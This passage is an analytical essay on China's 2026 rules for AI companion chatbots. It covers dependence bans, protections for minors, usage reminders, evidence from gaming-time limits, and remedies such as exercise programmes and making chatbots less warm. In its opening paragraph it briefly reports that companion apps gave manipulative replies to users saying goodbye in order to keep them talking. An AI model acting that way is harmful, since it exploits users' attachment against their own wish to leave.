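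Under the Measures, companies may not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact or induce dependence. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) also lists excessive catering to users among the banned practices. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep them talking, which would rule out the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the company must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that AI is generating the replies. The Measures do not define those signs.

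The rules are strictest for minors. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other services of this kind. A "minor mode" must include time limits and periodic reminders of reality, and parents must be able to block characters and restrict spending. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. Some of them may have been describing a passing mood, such as after an argument with a friend, rather than a lasting preference.

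The final text is stricter on minors than the December 2025 draft, which would have let them use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. But it drops the draft's requirements that companies assess how dependent each user was and have a human take over the conversation if someone clearly stated an intention to commit suicide. Companies must still intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger. Singer and Sheehan report a worry that a human takeover could make things worse, because a stranger would suddenly join a conversation the user thought was private.

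Under the Measures, adults who are isolated or depressed get no special protection unless they are elderly. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people, and propose adding mental condition. Their proposal fits the evidence that distress often comes before heavy use, but it would require companies to find out which users are unwell, and many users would reasonably object.

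The fines are small. They reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and 200,000 yuan where a violation has harmed someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which is probably the greater deterrent.

### What became of the two-hour reminder

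The draft would have required a reminder to pause after more than two hours of continuous use. The final version only requires a reminder, every two hours, to pay attention to how long one has been using the service. The reminder can appear in a pop-up or in the conversation itself, so a companion chatbot could presumably deliver it in character.

Lawyers have read this duty differently. Latham & Watkins say companies owe the reminder to users who show signs of dependence. In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, the reminder has its own sentence and applies to any user. Xinhua also lists it separately from the pop-ups for dependent users, so the broader reading is probably right.

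On either reading, an adult can dismiss the message and carry on. This is the main difference from China's gaming rules, which lock young players out.

### The limits on young gamers

Singer and Sheehan describe the chatbot rules as the first use of China's anti-addiction toolkit on AI systems. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* traces the toolkit to 2005, when the press regulator began organising technical standards and real-name checks for an anti-addiction system in online games. In November 2019, the government limited under-18s to an hour and a half of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. From September 2021, it allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

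The best-known evaluation, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), analysed records from more than 2.4 billion gaming profiles over the 11 weeks before and after the 2019 limits began. It found no sign that heavy play fell. In an average week, 0.77% of profiles played heavily (more than four hours a day, six days a week) before the limits, and 0.88% did afterwards. Many other countries saw similar or larger rises over the same weeks, so the limits probably did not cause the increase. A check around the 2021 limits also found no fall in heavy play.

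These results are weaker evidence about minors than they seem, because the records covered players of all ages. If under-18s accounted for a tenth of heavy play, limits that ended all of their heavy play would have cut the total by only a tenth. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance that only a doubling of the odds of heavy play would matter in practice. The equivalent reduction would be a halving, which a policy for minors could achieve only if minors accounted for about half of all heavy play.

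Studies of young people suggest that the 2021 limits reduced their gaming. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 pupils with an average age of about 11. Reported play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day, and 93.6% of pupils appeared to comply. The 44-minute average is hard to reconcile with that compliance rate, because the law allows only three hours in an ordinary week, or about 26 minutes a day. Either many pupils broke the rule or they included offline games, which it does not cover. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

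*Restricting Video Games in China*, an undated working paper by Wang, uses a national survey to compare minors with slightly older teenagers before and after the 2021 gaming limits. The limits cut minors' internet use by 56 minutes a day, but Wang found no measurable improvement in study effort, grades or health, and self-reported well-being fell slightly. The survey included fewer than a thousand high-school-age respondents per round, so it could have missed small benefits. Exam results from 19,203 pupils in one city hint at some, because scores in academic schools and areas with good internet access dipped modestly once pupils turned 18 and the limits no longer applied.

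Wang also cites reports that about a third of minors evaded the limits by using their parents' accounts. Teenagers who have lost control of their gaming have the strongest reason to do this, so average playing time could fall while the worst cases continued.

This evidence suggests that an enforced limit can reduce chatbot use without noticeably improving people's lives. It offers little basis for judging reminders that adults can ignore.

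### Reminders in the United States and in ChatGPT

American lawmakers have adopted similar reminders. California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and New York also has a law on AI companions. OpenAI voluntarily added break prompts to ChatGPT in August 2025.

| | Who gets the reminder | When | What it tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, draft | Any user | After two hours of continuous use | Pause |
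| China, final text | Any user | Every two hours of continuous use | Pay attention to the time |
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| New York | Any user | At the start, then at least every three hours | They are not talking to a human |
| ChatGPT | People in long sessions | OpenAI decides | Consider a break |

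The messages address different problems. A break prompt could help someone who has lost track of time, but Daniel, the invented warehouse worker, already knows that it is two in the morning and that he has a shift at seven. New York's message would be more relevant to someone like the software developer who came to believe that her husband was writing the chatbot's replies. Most people attached to a companion already know it is a machine, so being told again may make little difference.

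The laws also differ in enforcement. California lets users sue for damages, while Chinese officials supervise companies directly. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026), a comparison based on China's draft, argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, leaves the relationship to the user's choice and steps in only to prevent extremes such as suicide, whereas China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable and protects their ties with other people. This is partly right but overstates the American position, since California's law also requires interruptions every three hours for teenagers, which goes beyond preventing such extremes.

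### Why hours are a poor signal

Even in gaming, researchers do not agree on how much play is too much. Zendle and colleagues mention one study that set the threshold for heavy play at two hours a day and another that set it at 30 hours a week. They chose four hours a day as their own threshold, partly because clinicians in focus groups had described that amount as a possible sign of disordered play. They also cite large studies in which total playing time explained little of the variation in well-being. In one set of interviews, people with gaming problems said games got in the way of the life they wanted, while dedicated esports players said games were part of the life they wanted.

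Chatbots make the problem worse. An assistant may be open for nine hours while its user types for forty minutes, and the Measures do not specify how long a gap ends a period of "continuous use". Excluding work tools avoids some false alarms, but Ruth, the invented office employee who can no longer write a report, would then never get a warning. A general time limit wouldn't trigger one either, because she uses the assistant for an hour a day.

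A short conversation can matter more than a long one. A retired man might talk to a companion chatbot for twenty minutes each evening, at the time he used to phone his brother. That would not be long enough to trigger a time limit. Whether he has a problem depends on whether he still talks to his brother at other times, and on whether the change bothers him.

People who use a chatbot for hours a day may also feel that it helps them. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate who talked for more than five hours a day to a chatbot based on a video-game character. Li said that it had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She used a chatbot about as much as Daniel does, but the article reports no lost work or failed attempts to stop. That doesn't establish that she was fine, and a doctor would have to ask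 her to find out.

Companies could look for more specific signs of impaired control than total hours, such as someone repeatedly deleting an account and coming back, or often chatting through the night before work. But a company can't see a missed shift or a neglected friend, so it can't diagnose anyone from its logs.

### An exercise programme for students

Treatment trials could show more directly whether remedies for other addictions work for chatbot users. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* reports an early attempt that adapted an exercise programme from research on internet addiction. The programme assumes that sport can meet needs for company, competence and independence that students would otherwise try to meet online.

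The researchers invited students whose questionnaire scores put them at mild or moderate risk, and 32 took part. For six months, they played a sport of their choice for 90 minutes three times a week, with coaching at weekends. Among the 30 students included in the analysis, the average score fell from 49 to 35 on a scale from 16 to 80, where mild risk starts at 40. Twenty-five of them finished below 40.

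This is weak evidence that exercise works, because there was no comparison group. The researchers chose students for their high scores, and some of those scores would probably have fallen anyway. The participants had also volunteered for a programme meant to reduce their AI use, and knew what answers the researchers hoped for. The questionnaire's definition of AI included algorithmic feeds, so a student who scrolled less but used chatbots as much as before could have got a lower score.

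Some details of the report also raise doubts. It gives different reasons in different places for excluding two participants. One is that they had exercised too lightly, and the other is that their own accounts did not match the activity records. The published statistics on harm to study and work imply that nearly everyone improved by about 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.4, but questionnaire answers rarely change so uniformly.

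A better trial would randomly assign volunteers to sport, another weekly group activity or a waiting list. If the other activity, such as a choir, worked as well as sport, the benefit would probably come from company or from having something else to do. Role-players on Reddit who replaced chatbots with other hobbies reported something similar.

### Making companions less affectionate

If a chatbot's manner creates the attachment, companies could change that manner instead of limiting how long people use it. In the closest test, a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, reserved chatbots produced the dependency-like pattern slightly less often than warm ones. Even this small benefit could add up across millions of users, and the chatbots would be almost as helpful.

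Small reductions in warmth might increase attachment, since attachment in that trial peaked at a moderately warm setting. A company that toned down an extremely warm companion could make it more appealing.

The trial also tested prevention, in people who were starting with a new chatbot. Making a companion less warm when someone already loves it is a different intervention, and could cause the kind of distress that followed Replika's 2023 update. Making chatbots emotionally reserved by default therefore seems safer for new users than for existing ones, who would need some warning before the change.

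### Notice before a companion changes or disappears

China's Measures require companies to tell users before ending a service, or to announce the closure promptly if they can't give advance notice, but set no minimum notice period. The first large test came on the day the rules took effect, when ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down their customisable characters. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, reported the plans on 5 July, ten days before the closure.

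The Measures did not ban companions for adults, so the companies went further than the law required. Doubao called the closure a product adjustment, and one industry observer told Ma and Zhang that the features may also have had limited commercial value. Still, the timing makes the new rules a likely cause. If so, the rules led some heavy users to lose their companions before these services ever sent them a two-hour reminder.

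Doubao gave users until 15 October to export their conversations. Sixth Tone reports that users could also move their characters to a sister app, though some doubted the characters would be the same. Chen Yu, a doctoral student who researches AI companionship, wants platforms to offer ways to mourn, save memories and move characters.

These measures suit grief better than addiction. Another user in the article, also surnamed Chen, had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a chatbot modelled on her ex-boyfriend. Sixth Tone describes her chatting as an addiction that made her cling to the past. After the closure, she moved her data to the sister app and paid for a new version on another platform, but neither felt the same. Helping her migrate the character may have prolonged the problem. A farewell conversation and a saved transcript might have eased the loss without restarting the habit.

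The experiment by Kim and colleagues supports warning people before an AI interaction ends, but it does not show how much notice they need after two years with the same companion.

### Practice without AI

The remedy for a lost skill is to use it again. Ruth's employer could have her write one report a week unaided and check whether she improves. She might use the assistant just as much for everything else, so a time limit would not address the lost skill.

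The best evidence, such as the Turkish school trial of a chatbot that gave hints, supports making sure people still practise while they are learning a skill. Ruth already had the skill and let it lapse, so she might relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it, or she might no longer see the point. Her employer would also have to accept slower reports for a while.

### Treating loneliness and depression

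If people use chatbots heavily because they are lonely or depressed, helping with those problems should reduce the use. The surveys that followed people over time make this plausible. One simple approach is to put lonely people in touch with each other, as in the two-week experiment in which students texted a stranger. But those students had not sought help for chatbot dependence, and an isolated fifty-year-old may find it much harder to meet a willing stranger.

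Treating the loneliness and limiting the chatbot may also work better together, since a break alone seemed to help a little in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. A therapist could combine a break from the app with help getting Daniel back to football, so that he had somewhere to go in the hours he used to spend on it. If he felt less lonely after three months but still reinstalled the app every week, he would also need help controlling his use.
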